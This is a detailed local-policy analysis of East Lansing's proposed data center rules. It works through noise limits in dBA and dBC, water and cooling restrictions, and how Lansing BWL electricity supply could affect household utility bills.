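Most of a data center's noise comes from getting rid of heat. Fans blow hot air out of the building or push outside air across warm coils. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, have noisy compressors. Backup generators are engines that also make noise when they run during power cuts and tests.

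Many of these machines produce a steady tone. Bray and Dominici (2026) trace the tones to their sources in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, a review from Harvard's school of public health. A transformer on the North American grid hums mainly at 120 hertz, or vibrations per second. A fan's tone depends on how often a blade passes a given point, so a six-blade fan turning 1,180 times a minute produces a tone of 118 hertz. Consultants who analyzed broadcast audio of a North Dakota data center found a 118-hertz tone and inferred that it came from such a fan. East Lansing could use the same method to identify the machine causing a complaint.

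### Decibels and low tones

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so doubling the sound energy always adds 3 dB and multiplying it by ten always adds 10 dB. *Proposed Data Center Noise Ordinance* (Sevener, 2026), an acoustician's presentation for the Detroit suburb of Wixom, described a 3 dB increase as just perceptible and a 10 dB increase as twice as loud.

A sound meter can also weight its reading by discounting some pitches before adding up the total. A-weighting (dBA) discounts low tones, much as human hearing does, while C-weighting (dBC) counts them almost fully. Both cover the whole range of hearing, although East Lansing Info described the proposal as setting limits on two frequencies.

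Suppose a hum at 63 hertz, close to the C two octaves below middle C, measures 60 dB unweighted at the property line. A-weighting subtracts about 26 dB at that pitch and C-weighting about 1 dB, so the hum measures 34 dBA and 59 dBC. That is 11 dB below the night dBA limit but 4 dB above the night dBC limit. The reason for having both limits is that, with a dBA limit alone, the operator could make the hum 11 dB louder and still comply.

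The table gives the loudest single tone, in unweighted decibels, that each night limit would allow.

| Pitch of the tone | Under the 45 dBA limit | Under the 55 dBC limit |
|---|---|---|
| 63 hertz | 71 dB | 56 dB |
| 125 hertz | 61 dB | 55 dB |
| 250 hertz | 54 dB | 55 dB |
| 1,000 hertz | 45 dB | 55 dB |

The dBC limit is stricter for tones below about 200 hertz, which include the main transformer hum and the North Dakota fan. The dBA limit is stricter for higher tones, such as the 630 to 1,000 hertz tone at a data center in Chandler, Arizona, which Bray and Dominici list as a documented noise case.

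East Lansing's proposed dBC limits are lower than some others. The City of Wixom's *An Ordinance to Amend the Wixom Code of Ordinances* (2026), a June draft, has the same dBA limits next to homes but allows 70 dBC by day and 60 dBC at night. Prince William County, Virginia, allows 73 dBC and 68 dBC, according to Sevener.

One technical objection to dBC limits this low is that a reading of 55 dBC may overstate how loud a hum seems. According to the acoustics consultancy Acentech, C-weighting represents people's response to very loud sounds, above about 85 dB, better than A-weighting does, but is worse for quiet and medium ones. The better argument for the limit is that low tones are hard to keep out. Bray and Dominici explain that house walls block them least, that they bend around barriers, and that a room's shape can amplify them indoors.

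### Could a data center on a two-acre lot comply?

A square two-acre lot, about the average size of the city's industrial parcels, is 295 feet on each side, so equipment in the middle is about 150 feet from the property line.

Suppose a cooling unit produces 65 dBA at 50 feet, with open ground and no wall around it. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so it falls by about 9.5 dB between 50 and 150 feet. At a property line 150 feet away, the unit's noise would be 55.5 dBA, just above the daytime limit and 10.5 dB above the night limit.

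A larger data center would need many such units. Ten of them close together produce ten times the sound energy of one, which raises the reading at the property line to 65.5 dBA. To meet the night limit through distance alone, the units would have to be nearly 1,600 feet from the line. That would take a square lot of about 230 acres.

On two acres, the developer would instead have to make the ten units about 20 dB quieter, which may be possible. Bray and Dominici estimate that designs that remove or greatly shrink the large fans are 15 to 30 dB quieter than the noisiest air-cooled equipment. But they based this on the sound power of individual machines, and nobody has yet compared whole data centers that differ only in their cooling. Walls around the equipment would also help, but less with low tones, so the dBC limit might be harder to meet than the dBA limit.

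Where the city measures noise makes a large difference. The draft rules of Linn Valley, Kansas, set the same 55 and 45 dBA limits but apply them at the nearest home, which must be at least 500 feet away. The sound level drops another 10.5 dB between 150 and 500 feet. Wixom's draft applies the same limits at residential property lines.

In East Lansing's industrial zones, the lot next to a data center might be a repair shop that is empty at night. A 45 dBA limit at that boundary could require expensive equipment even though nobody sleeps there. The council could apply the night limits only where a data center's noise reaches residential land. This would protect residents just as well and give developers less reason to argue that the limits exclude data centers from the few parcels where the city allows them. However, the workgroup's version would also protect neighboring land if its use later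 changed.

Regulating noise directly makes sense on such small lots, and the University of Michigan guide suggests considering it instead of relying on large setbacks.

### How loud are real data centers?

Bray and Dominici searched scientific databases, government records, court filings and news archives for noise measurements at named data centers. The readings ranged from 39 dBA to above 70 dBA. They were taken at different distances and with different instruments, including residents' own meters, so they can't show how loud a typical data center is. None came from a peer-reviewed study with calibrated equipment. Quiet data centers are probably underrepresented, since most sites are measured only after neighbors complain. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a broader review, also found few systematic studies of the noise.

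Individual cases are still a useful check on East Lansing's limits. After Amazon modified the fans at its data centers in Prince William County, noise at the nearby Great Oak subdivision fell from roughly 58–65 dBA to 48–55 dBA. Local residents estimated that the work cost $30 million. C-weighted averages measured later were about 60–63 dBC. At these levels, the site would meet East Lansing's daytime limits but fail both night limits.

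In Sterling, Virginia, a county supervisor measured 51 to 53 dBA at a residential property line near a Vantage data center. That is within the county's 55 dBA limit, but residents complained of a hum and vibration. East Lansing's night limit would be 6 to 8 dB below those readings. But the Vantage site runs gas turbines continuously to generate its own power, so it isn't a good guide to a data center that draws power from the grid.

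The best measurements come from consultants Microsoft hired to check a data center near Sydney, Australia. They measured 56 dBA two meters from a transformer and 59 dBA at the outside vent of an air-handling unit. Either machine alone would produce well under 45 dBA at 150 feet. A large building has many such machines, but the figures suggest a small data center with quiet equipment could meet the limits.

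### Are steady hums more annoying?

For *Subjective Evaluation on the Annoyance of Environmental Noise Containing Low-Frequency Tonal Components* (2021), Yonemura, Lee and Sakamoto played ten-second sounds in a Tokyo laboratory to 60 adults, who imagined they were trying to sleep or relax at home. Most of the sounds combined background noise of 25 to 35 dBA with a tone between 40 and 400 hertz. The participants rated each sound's annoyance from 1 to 7, and the researchers analyzed the ratings of the 51 people who answered consistently.

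The researchers then calculated that plain noise would have to be between 0 and 7 dB louder to cause the same annoyance. Tones bothered people more when the background was quieter, which suggests that a hum would be more of a problem on a quiet residential street than beside a busy road. The effect was also larger for higher-pitched tones. The experiment can't show how people feel after months of living with a hum.

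*Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound*, a research review, reports on a survey of almost 4,000 people in three Dutch cities. Low humming, for example from ventilators, highly annoyed 7% of them, while road traffic, construction, mopeds and neighbors each highly annoyed between 13% and 22%. At night, people in places with more background noise were somewhat less annoyed by humming, which fits the Tokyo result. Sound insulation on the front of a home made no clear difference.

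Neither study involved data centers, and Bray and Dominici found no study of the health of people who live near one. The evidence gives East Lansing a good reason to regulate hums as a nuisance, but it doesn't establish that a particular decibel level harms health.

Some cities set lower limits for noise with a clear pitch. Wixom's draft would subtract 10 dB from its limits for a drone, hum or screech, so a humming machine could produce only 35 dBA beside a home at night. Sevener recommended the 10 dB penalty based on experience but noted that 5 dB is the usual choice. The Tokyo results fit a 5 dB penalty better. East Lansing Info's account of the workgroup's proposal includes no such penalty. The strict dBC limits would partly make up for the lack of a penalty on low hums but would do little about a high-pitched whine.

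### Three rounds of noise studies

The workgroup would require operators to have independent noise studies done before construction, after construction and then every year. The city would choose the testing firm, which would give the firm less reason to favor developers than if it depended on them for work. Wixom's draft would instead have a second expert check the consultant's work at the applicant's expense.

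For the study before construction, Wixom's draft has the consultant first record the existing noise for at least 24 hours near the closest homes in each of the four compass directions. A computer model then predicts how the data center's sound will spread, using the manufacturers' noise figures for the specific machines in the final version.

After construction, Wixom would require noise measurements with all the equipment running. The building would have to pass before the city issued a certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use it. This is a sensible rule for East Lansing to copy, because a developer with an empty building has a strong reason to fix the noise quickly. Once customers rely on the servers, shutting down even part of the site becomes much harder.

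The yearly studies would pick up later changes, such as worn fans or denser servers that need more cooling. But a test on a cold January night could miss the noise the fans make on a hot July night, so East Lansing could require the yearly test to be done in summer. Bray and Dominici recommend measuring for at least 72 hours, and ideally five to seven days including a weekend, while recording how hard the cooling system is working.

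### What the ordinance still has to settle

The city has to decide whether the limits apply to an average or to the loudest moment. Suppose a generator test produces 58 dBA at the property line for half an hour, and the site is nearly silent for the rest of the hour. The hourly average is 55 dBA, so the test would meet a 55 dBA limit on the average but exceed the same limit on the loudest moment. Wixom uses hourly averages, so a slamming truck door doesn't count as a violation.

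A noise limit is much weaker when it is averaged over a longer period. Mason's data center ordinance, which the city later repealed, limited average noise over any 24-hour period to 55 dBA at boundaries with residential areas, according to WKAR's *Mason passes new rules for data centers over public outcry* (2026). A data center could have met that limit while producing 55 dBA all night, 10 dB more than East Lansing would allow. It could also have produced 50 dBA for 23 hours and 67 dBA for one hour, even at 3 a.m. Because dBA measurements give little weight to low frequencies, the limit would also have done little about low hums, allowing a steady 63-hertz hum to reach 81 dB.

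A 24-hour average can be strict if it counts night noise more heavily. Williamstown Township's March draft (2026) would limit data centers that serve one organization to 45 dBA Lden, a daily average that normally adds 5 dB to evening noise and 10 dB to night noise. Equipment that runs steadily would have to stay at or below about 39 dBA, 6 dB below East Lansing's night limit.

Background noise also complicates measurement. Suppose traffic already produces 45 dBA at the property line at night and a new data center adds another 45 dBA. The meter would read 48 dBA, even though the data center alone meets the limit. The operator can't easily turn everything off to measure the traffic alone, so the city would need the background measurements from before construction. Low tones make this harder because distant traffic also produces them and could use up much of the 55 dBC limit by itself.

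Mason's staff rejected many requests for stricter limits because suburbs have more background noise than rural areas. The city council later adopted tougher noise and vibration limits that residents had proposed by petition. Mayor Russell Whipple agreed with several parts but thought others might amount to exclusionary zoning or arbitrary enforcement, according to WKAR's *Mason City Council adopts citizen-initiated noise ordinance with plans to amend* (2026). East Lansing could reduce that risk by measuring night noise around its eight industrial parcels before the council votes. If background noise already exceeds 45 dBA or 55 dBC, the ordinance should apply the limits only to noise from the data center itself.

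The city also needs a rule for two data centers side by side. If each produces 45 dBA at the same neighbor's boundary, the combined noise there is 48 dBA, even though each building complies on its own.

Generator tests need their own hours. At Microsoft's Sydney site, enclosed generators running without a load measured 52 to 58 dBA at distances of about 65 to 200 feet. A test could therefore exceed East Lansing's daytime limit on a small lot, and would almost certainly exceed the nighttime limit. Wixom's draft allows routine tests only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on non-holiday weekdays. It applies the noise limits to those tests but exempts generators during a power outage, when the operator has little choice but to run them.

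The proposal also needs consequences for a failed study. Wixom could issue citations, charge fees or revoke the permit, and could require continuous monitoring after complaints. East Lansing should put such powers in the ordinance and in each permit from the start, because adding them to a permit later would require the landowner's agreement.

An operator could meet the limits and still be sued, because a noise can be a legal nuisance without breaking an ordinance. In *The Hum Next Door*, a market article from a commercial property firm, Boring describes a class action against a facility in Dowagiac, Michigan, that allegedly runs below the city's daytime noise limit.

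## What would the rules do about water?

In late October 2026, the workgroup planned to suggest prohibiting data centers from cooling their servers by evaporating large amounts of water. Earlier that month, Bartley had said the group was interested in requiring closed-loop cooling. That requirement would not necessarily have the same effect, because a data center can have a closed loop and still evaporate water continuously.

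### How a data center gets rid of heat

In a large building with evaporative cooling, the servers heat the air around them, or a liquid that runs through plates on the chips. This heat passes into a loop of water inside the building. A chiller or heat exchanger transfers it to a second stream of water, which pumps send to a cooling tower outside. There the water trickles down while a fan draws air through it, and a small part of the water evaporates. Evaporation takes a lot of energy, most of it from the remaining water, which cools down and goes back to collect more heat.

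Evaporating water leaves its minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the remaining water and adds fresh water to keep the minerals from clogging the equipment. In an evaporative system, 80 to 85% of the water evaporates and most of the rest goes to the sewer, according to *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026), a report by the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, a policy institute.

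A closed loop can work more like a car radiator. According to East Lansing Info, pumps send water through the chips and then to large fans, which blow the heat away before the same water returns. One filling can last for years.

Fans alone can cool the water only if it is warmer than the outdoor air. On a 90°F afternoon, the air can cool water that leaves the chips at 110°F. But if the servers need water at 60°F, the building also needs a chiller that afternoon, and the chiller's compressor uses a lot of electricity.

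### Is five million gallons a day realistic?

Bartley told residents that East Lansing and Meridian Township together use 11.6 million gallons of water a day. He gave the example of a data center that wanted five million, according to East Lansing Info. That would be 43% of what the two communities use.

The water supplier's figure is much lower. The East Lansing-Meridian Water and Sewer Authority pumped 1.9 billion gallons to the two communities in 2025, or about 5.2 million a day, according to its *2025 Drinking Water Quality Report*. Five million gallons would be 96% of that daily amount.

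The lower figure is more believable as a daily average. The authority's system serves 58,600 residents and businesses, so 5.2 million gallons is about 89 gallons a day for each, while 11.6 million would be nearly 200. Bartley's higher figure may be the demand on the busiest summer day, but the council should ask staff where it comes from.

The difference matters because data centers evaporate the most water in hot weather, when people also water their lawns. The authority can produce 15 million gallons a day, according to MapQuest's *East Lansing Meridian Water & Sewer Authority*, a directory listing generated from the authority's website. If the two communities use 11.6 million gallons on the day of highest demand, only 3.4 million would be left for a data center.

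A data center would have to be roughly 540 megawatts to evaporate five million gallons of water a day. Evaporating a liter takes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a 100-megawatt data center gives off 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, enough to evaporate 3.5 million liters, or about 930,000 gallons. If only 80% of the five million gallons evaporated, the data center would have to be about 430 megawatts.

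The table applies the same calculation to smaller sites. It assumes that evaporation removes all the heat and that 80% of the water evaporates. Actual use would usually be lower, since some heat leaves by warming the air, especially in cold weather.

| Power of the data center | Water drawn per day | Share of 5.2 million gallons | Share of 11.6 million gallons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 120,000 gallons | 2% | 1% |
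| 24 megawatts | 280,000 gallons | 5% | 2% |
| 60 megawatts | 700,000 gallons | 13% | 6% |
| 100 megawatts | 1.2 million gallons | 22% | 10% |
| 430 megawatts | 5 million gallons | 96% | 43% |

These estimates are consistent with figures for real projects. House, a reporter for Bridge Michigan, gave a little over one million gallons a day as a typical ballpark figure. Among the data centers for which the Citizens Research Council of Michigan found fairly reliable figures, xAI's Colossus, near Memphis, uses the most water, at three million gallons a day.

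A data center that needed five million gallons of water a day is not plausible on East Lansing's existing industrial land. It would use about 20 times as much power as the 24-megawatt center that Deep Green proposed in Lansing. Even in a 500,000-square-foot building, the workgroup's upper limit, it would use roughly a kilowatt per square foot, about as much as a running microwave oven. A one-story building that size would also cover more than half of the city's industrial land.

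Bartley's example is therefore a worst case that would require the council to rezone a large site. But a smaller, 60-megawatt center with evaporative cooling could still add 13% to the authority's average daily output, and several could add much more.

### Which wording would save the water?

If the ordinance requires only "closed-loop cooling", a developer could seal the loop that runs past the servers and connect it through a chiller to an ordinary evaporative tower. A 60-megawatt building could then satisfy the wording while drawing 700,000 gallons of water on a hot day.

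Requiring the tower itself to be closed would not fix this. A closed-circuit cooling tower keeps the cooling fluid inside a coil and sprays other water over the outside. The sprayed water evaporates, so this kind of tower can use about as much water as an open one.

Prohibiting evaporative cooling is better because evaporation is what consumes the water. The rule still needs a numeric limit, though. Staff and developers could disagree about what counts as "a great amount" of water, and a ban on all evaporation could also rule out a small humidifier that keeps static electricity from damaging the servers.

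The city could combine the ban on evaporative cooling with a metered limit on a data center's total water use. A limit of 10,000 gallons a day, for example, would be enough for bathrooms and humidifiers but would support less than one megawatt of evaporative cooling. The ordinance would need exceptions for firefighting and for filling the cooling loop.

A daily limit would protect the water system better than a yearly one. Some mostly dry cooling systems spray water on their coils during the hottest hours. A 60-megawatt center that sprayed for 100 hours a year might use only about three million gallons, a little over 1% of what it would use if it cooled by evaporation all year. But during those hours it could draw water as fast as a fully evaporative center, when the authority had the least to spare.

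The limit should also cover private wells. Michigan requires approval before anyone operates pumps that can withdraw at least 70 gallons a minute, or about 100,000 gallons a day, according to the University of Michigan guide. The state checks whether the withdrawal would harm nearby streams and rivers. A data center of up to about eight megawatts that uses evaporative cooling could stay below that threshold. One of the state's tax exemptions requires municipal water, but a developer who doesn't claim it could drill a well.

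A regional safeguard would not apply even to Bartley's example. Great Lakes rules require prior notice and a chance for comment for new uses that *consume* more than five million gallons a day, according to GSGP, the organization of the region's governors and premiers. A data center that drew five million gallons a day and evaporated 80% of it would consume only four million.

The design of the largest data center planned in Michigan suggests that developers can accept a ban on evaporative cooling. The 1,400-megawatt Oracle and OpenAI project in Saline Township will use a closed loop instead, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan reported. With evaporative cooling, it could evaporate about 13 million gallons of water a day. Under the current plan, it will need water from its wells mainly for bathrooms, maintenance and fire suppression. The developer must monitor groundwater levels and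 is financially liable if the project affects the water supply to nearby properties.

### What does dry cooling cost?

Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity. A fan blowing dry air cannot cool water below the outdoor air temperature, as evaporation can, so on hot days a dry system has to run its fans harder or use a chiller more. According to the University of Michigan guide, closed-loop systems also currently cost more than open evaporative ones, and there is little public data on how much energy and water each cooling technology uses.

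The amount of extra electricity depends heavily on the design and the weather. Michigan's cool climate reduces it, because fans alone can provide much of the cooling for most of the year. The extra demand would come mostly on summer afternoons, when air conditioners are also running, and any new demand could affect household bills.

For example, if dry cooling raised the electricity use of a 24-megawatt data center by 10%, the data center would use about 21,000 more megawatt-hours a year, enough for more than 2,000 homes. The developer would have to pay for that electricity every year, in addition to buying more expensive equipment.

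Power plants would offset some of the water savings, because many of them also evaporate water. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan calculated that producing a megawatt-hour of electricity in the state consumed about 180 gallons of water on average in 2024. At that rate, generating the extra electricity in the example would consume about 10,000 gallons a day, while dry cooling would keep around 224,000 gallons from evaporating at the data center. Dry cooling would have to use more than twice as much electricity as the rest of the data center before power plants consumed as much water as it saved.

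In 2023, US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site and 211 billion through their electricity use, according to the University of Michigan guide. Most of that electricity runs the computers, which need it whichever cooling system the building has, so the national figures can mislead when used to compare cooling systems.

Dry cooling can also make the workgroup's noise limits harder to meet, because it has to move much more air. Twice as many identical fans would add 3 dB at the property line. One solution is to use larger coolers with slower fans. By standard engineering rules for fans, halving the speed cuts a fan's noise by about 15 dB and its power use by seven-eighths. It also halves the airflow, so the building needs twice as many fans, but together they are still about 12 dB quieter and use a quarter of the power. The larger coolers take up more space, however,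 which is scarce on a two-acre lot. The city should therefore ask for the cooling plan and the noise study together, based on the same equipment.

A data center can also supply its heat to customers. WKAR (2025) reported that Deep Green planned to send heat from its Lansing data center into the BWL's hot water system, replacing some natural gas. This requires a nearby heating network, and the data center would still need another way to shed heat when customers wanted less, such as in summer.

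### Who supplies the water and takes the wastewater?

East Lansing and Meridian Township jointly fund and govern the East Lansing-Meridian Water and Sewer Authority. It pumps groundwater from 28 wells, treats it, and delivers it to the two communities, each of which owns its pipes. The authority's *Wellhead Protection Plan* (2025) identifies the source as the Saginaw Aquifer, a layer of sandstone about 150 to 400 feet underground. The plan lists 29 active wells and says no major expansion is planned.

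The Citizens Research Council of Michigan argues that data centers generally don't threaten the state's water resources and that no new laws are needed. It also points out that a large customer can bring a utility enough revenue to limit rate increases for everyone else. Its argument about supply is reasonable for Michigan as a whole, where users consumed about 165 billion gallons of water in 2024, but the two communities can't easily draw on the rest of the state's water. A data center that consumed four million gallons a day would use nearly 1.5 billion a year, compared with the authority's total output of 1.9 billion.

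East Lansing's treatment plant takes wastewater from the city, Meridian Township and MSU, according to East Lansing Info. The city's sewers are almost 100 years old and used to overflow just upstream of the plant in heavy rain. EPA's *Headworks Upgrade & Outfall Retrofit* (2024) explains that East Lansing received $31 million in financing for work that included a relief sewer.

A 60-megawatt evaporative data center could send about 140,000 gallons a day to that plant. The water may contain chemicals that prevent corrosion and kill bacteria, and according to the University of Michigan guide, these could strain a plant not equipped to handle them. A closed loop normally discharges almost nothing, but operators may have to drain it for maintenance. If the liquid contains glycol, an antifreeze, they may have to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The city could require operators to disclose the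 chemicals and get approval before draining a loop into the sewer.

### Could the city refuse to supply a data center?

East Lansing connects customers through its own pipes, while the authority produces the water. The city could therefore refuse service itself, or the two communities could agree on a policy through the authority. According to the University of Michigan guide, Michigan's Safe Drinking Water Act requires public systems to keep adequate capacity for existing customers. This gives the city a good reason to refuse a customer it can't reliably serve, but a weaker one to refuse a small data center that would barely affect the system.

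The Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which serves communities in southeast Michigan, went further in April 2026, when its board voted not to supply or promise water or sewer service to large and mid-size data centers for 12 months, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*. The ban also covers AI and high-performance computing facilities. The utility wants to complete several environmental and water system studies in the meantime.

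Ypsilanti Township, which can't use zoning to stop the University of Michigan's planned facility, had asked for the ban. Township Supervisor Brenda Stumbo, who also sits on the utility's board, said two large data centers "could take our capacity just like that".

The available figures don't fully support that. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the university's project could use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day, and that a data center the company Thor Equities proposed nearby could use one million. The utility's director estimated the wastewater plant's spare capacity at four to five million gallons a day. Even if all the water from both projects went to the plant, it would take up 30 to 38% of that spare capacity.

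The need for up-to-date studies is a better argument. The utility's last wastewater master plan was from 2018, and the expected demand had changed quickly. In July 2025 the university project was expected to use only 200,000 gallons a day, and the utility thought it probably wouldn't strain its system, according to WEMU's *YCUA says proposed U-M data center likely won't strain water system* (2025). The later maximum was two and a half times that.

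The university's threat of legal action makes Ypsilanti's approach risky to copy. East Lansing could reduce the risk by basing its policy on how much water a customer wants instead of the type of business. For example, the city could require any new customer wanting more than 100,000 gallons a day to pay for a capacity study before it promises service. A bottling plant and a data center that put the same strain on the wells would then face the same rule.

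The authority may soon have better information for such a policy. According to a bid notice on ConstructConnect, it sought a consultant to update its reliability study in the 2025–26 fiscal year. The update could show how much water the wells can supply on the hottest days and how much of that the two communities already need.

A policy covering both communities would also apply in Meridian Township, where East Lansing's zoning has no force. An evaporative data center there could draw on the same wells as East Lansing, and the city treats all of the township's sewage, according to the township's *Public Works* page. The township seems likely to be receptive. WKAR reported that its supervisor, Scott Hendrickson, cited concerns about groundwater as one reason for the township's own moratorium. The southern part of the township would need separate arrangements because its water comes from the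 BWL.

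## Who would supply the electricity, and could household bills rise?

The workgroup proposes requiring data centers in East Lansing to get their electricity from the Lansing Board of Water and Light (BWL), East Lansing Info reported in October. Household bills could rise or fall as a result, depending mostly on what BWL has to build for a data center and what it charges the data center, and East Lansing has no vote on either.

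### Who runs BWL?

The city of Lansing owns BWL, which has about 97,000 electricity customers in and around the city. BWL is Michigan's largest municipally owned electric utility, according to a profile on BidNet Direct, a website for public contracts. Lansing's mayor appoints BWL's eight commissioners, and the City Council confirms them.

BWL's commissioners set its rates at public meetings. The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's energy regulator, approves the rates of investor-owned utilities such as Consumers Energy, but not BWL's. State law requires BWL to meet clean energy and energy-saving targets, and the regulator receives BWL's energy-saving plans.

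In November 2025 the Michigan Public Service Commission approved special terms for data centers that buy power from Consumers Energy. The terms were meant to protect households from rate increases, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulator approves plan to shield residential customers from data center rate* (2025). The state attorney general's department, a consumer group and several environmental groups took part in the case, according to the commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025). BWL's customers can comment on its rates, but no outside regulator checks whether BWL's commissioners have protected them.

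### How did East Lansing lose its seat?

East Lansing used to have a non-voting seat on the BWL board. Lansing voters created three such seats for the suburbs after a December 2013 ice storm, when suburban customers complained about poor communication, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Proposed Lansing City Charter goes to voters in November*.

Robert Nelson, East Lansing's first BWL representative, could ask questions and comment on plans such as a new gas-fired power plant. He resigned in protest when BWL declined to join a program that helped low-income customers with energy costs. BWL later changed course, and Nelson said in East Lansing Info's *East Lansing May Lose BWL Representation* that he thought his objections had some effect.

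The seat came into question after Altmann, then a councilmember, suggested in March 2025 that East Lansing could start its own utility, which would buy wholesale power and sell it to residents. He argued that East Lansing customers were subsidizing Lansing, because BWL pays about $25 million a year into Lansing's budget.

Lansing was rewriting its charter at the time. Brian Jeffries, who chaired the charter commission, thought a city considering a rival utility should not have access to BWL's financial and management information. He also said the non-voting members had missed meetings. East Lansing's city manager said the city had not studied the idea of a utility.

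On 4 November 2025, 65.9% of Lansing voters approved the new charter, according to the Lansing Regional Chamber's *2025 General Election Results* (2025). The charter removed all three suburban seats, and East Lansing residents could not vote on it.

Altmann told residents at the October 2026 meeting that the city had no representation or leverage on the board. The old seat had offered little leverage either, because its holder couldn't vote, but it gave the city early information. Two days after the charter vote, East Lansing's representative attended a committee meeting where Dick Peffley, BWL's general manager, described negotiations with several large customers.

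Residents can still pressure the board. At that same meeting, the committee backed a resolution that would have let Peffley sign contracts with data centers without another board vote. The board dropped the resolution after many objections, including one from an East Lansing resident, according to WKAR's *BWL scratches controversial resolution dealing with data centers* (2025). The new charter also requires two public hearings, instead of one, before a rate increase, and at least four public meetings a year with the general manager or a designee, according to the City of Lansing's *Your Charter. Your Choice!* (2025).

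### How can one customer change everyone's bill?

A hypothetical small utility sells a million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Its power plants, wires and staff cost $100 million a year, however much it sells. Fuel and purchased power cost another $50 per megawatt-hour. To break even, it charges $150 per megawatt-hour, so a household that uses six megawatt-hours a year pays $900.

A data center of about 24 megawatts then opens and uses 200,000 megawatt-hours a year. It pays for its power and contributes $4 million a year to the fixed costs. If the utility has enough spare capacity, its other customers cover the remaining $96 million, and the household's bill falls to $876.

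But if the utility has to build a substation, lines and generators that cost $10 million a year, household bills depend on who pays for them. The table shows the possible results.

| Situation | Fixed costs left for other customers | Household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $100 million | $900 |
| Data center uses spare capacity | $96 million | $876 |
| Other customers pay for the new equipment | $106 million | $936 |
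| Data center pays for the new equipment | $96 million | $876 |
| Data center closes early and leaves the equipment unpaid | $110 million | $960 |
| Data center closes early but pays off the equipment | $100 million | $900 |

The household's bill also depends on the price of power. If the utility has to pay $70 per megawatt-hour for the data center's electricity and averages that cost with the cost of its cheaper supply, the household pays $20 more a year. Charging the data center the full $70 avoids this increase.

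No contract can fully protect households from higher prices in the regional power market. If data centers across the Midwest raise those prices, BWL pays more for any power it buys in that market. East Lansing's zoning can't prevent that, and it can't stop BWL from serving a data center in Lansing that affects the same household rates.

### What would BWL charge a data center?

The Lansing Board of Water and Light (BWL) has a special rate for new loads of 30 megawatts or more. Its *Proposed Electric, Water, Steam, Hot Water and Chilled Water Rate Changes* (2026) sets out revised terms that would take effect on 1 October 2026. The customer would have to sign a contract of at least 15 years and pay market prices for its power. In BWL's example, energy, generating capacity and transmission come to about $46 per megawatt-hour. The customer would also pay for operations and for equipment built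 to serve it, plus a "system contribution charge", which would rise from 10% to 15%.

A customer that left before its contract ended would have to pay the remaining book value (the original cost minus the part already written off) of anything BWL had built specifically for it. BWL's recent substations cost roughly $28 million to $37 million each. If BWL built a $32 million substation for a data center and wrote it off evenly over 40 years, a data center that left after ten years would owe $24 million.

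The exit payment provides this protection only during the initial contract. After 15 years, the same substation would still have a book value of $20 million, or about $206 for each BWL electricity customer. To avoid leaving that balance, BWL could set the data center's equipment charge high enough to recover the whole cost before the contract ends.

A data center on East Lansing's existing industrial land would probably be too small for this rate. BWL's extra-large industrial rates have a similar exit payment and a ten-year minimum contract, but only for customers with a dedicated substation. Its large commercial rates have no minimum contract, but BWL would have built less for a customer on those rates, so other customers would have less to lose if that customer closed. BWL said in 2025 that data centers would need individual contracts, which could include stronger terms regardless of size.

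At the proposed extra-large rate for steady users, a 24-megawatt data center running at 90% of its maximum would pay about $21 million a year, or 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month pays about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour. Delivering a large, steady supply to one site costs less per kilowatt-hour than running wires to thousands of homes, so the gap doesn't prove that households would subsidize the data center.

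Some of the data center's $21 million would go to Lansing. In 2026 BWL and Lansing's administration negotiated a 6% "return on equity" for the city, according to the Lansing Board of Water and Light's *Committee of the Whole Meeting* (2026). The details suggest the 6% applies to BWL's sales. If so, Lansing would receive about $1.3 million a year from a data center in East Lansing.

### Does BWL have enough power?

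Minutes in the Lansing Board of Water and Light's *Regular Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) list the utility's existing load as 500 megawatts. A 24-megawatt data center would increase that load by about 5%, and a 1,000-megawatt one would triple it. The utility was considering joining the power market that serves much of the eastern US so it could buy 400 megawatts from a plant in Niles, in southwest Michigan.

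Peffley told the board that a 1,000-megawatt customer would cut the renewable share of BWL's power from 21% to 5%. Simple division gives 7%, but Peffley's figure may be lower because a data center runs almost constantly while other customers' use rises and falls. Either share would be far below the 50% that Peffley said the state requires by 2030.

Even a 24-megawatt data center would need about 95,000 megawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year to meet that 50% standard. The state's tax exemption has a clean energy condition, but a developer might not claim the exemption. BWL's proposed rate for the largest electricity users adds charges for new and replacement power plants, which could keep the cost of those plants off household bills. A data center too small for that rate would need similar terms in its contract to give households the same protection.

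### What is the evidence on bills?

Peffley told commissioners in November 2025 that new customers would pay for their own infrastructure and that household rates would rise more slowly as a result. The example of the invented utility shows how that could happen, but his prediction had not been tested at BWL. The utility had no customers with needs like a data center's, according to its draft resolution that month. Under the draft, rates would "hold other customers harmless", but it included no formula for calculating them.

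In August 2026, the Lansing Board of Water and Light (BWL) approved its latest rate increase, which adds $2.16 a month, or 2.1%, for a household using 500 kilowatt-hours (*BWL Board of Commissioners Approves Rate Increases*, 2026). BWL attributed the increase to costs such as new substations and cybersecurity, so it doesn't show whether data centers raise household bills.

Bartley told the Planning Commission in May that data centers had contributed to higher utility bills in some cities. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan reported that some hyperscale centers have been blamed for rate increases, but thought Michigan's grid could support substantial data center growth under current policies. In April 2026, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin changed We Energies' proposed data center rates to protect existing customers, according to its *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center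 Tariff, Makes Improvements to Protect Existing* (2026). BWL's rates don't get this kind of outside review.

Even modest increases matter to households with little to spare. East Lansing Info reported that, according to the planning staff's document on data centers, people in nearly half of Michigan's census tracts (small statistical areas, typically with a few thousand residents) spend 10% of their income on energy. The US Department of Energy considers a household energy burdened when utility costs reach 6% of its income.

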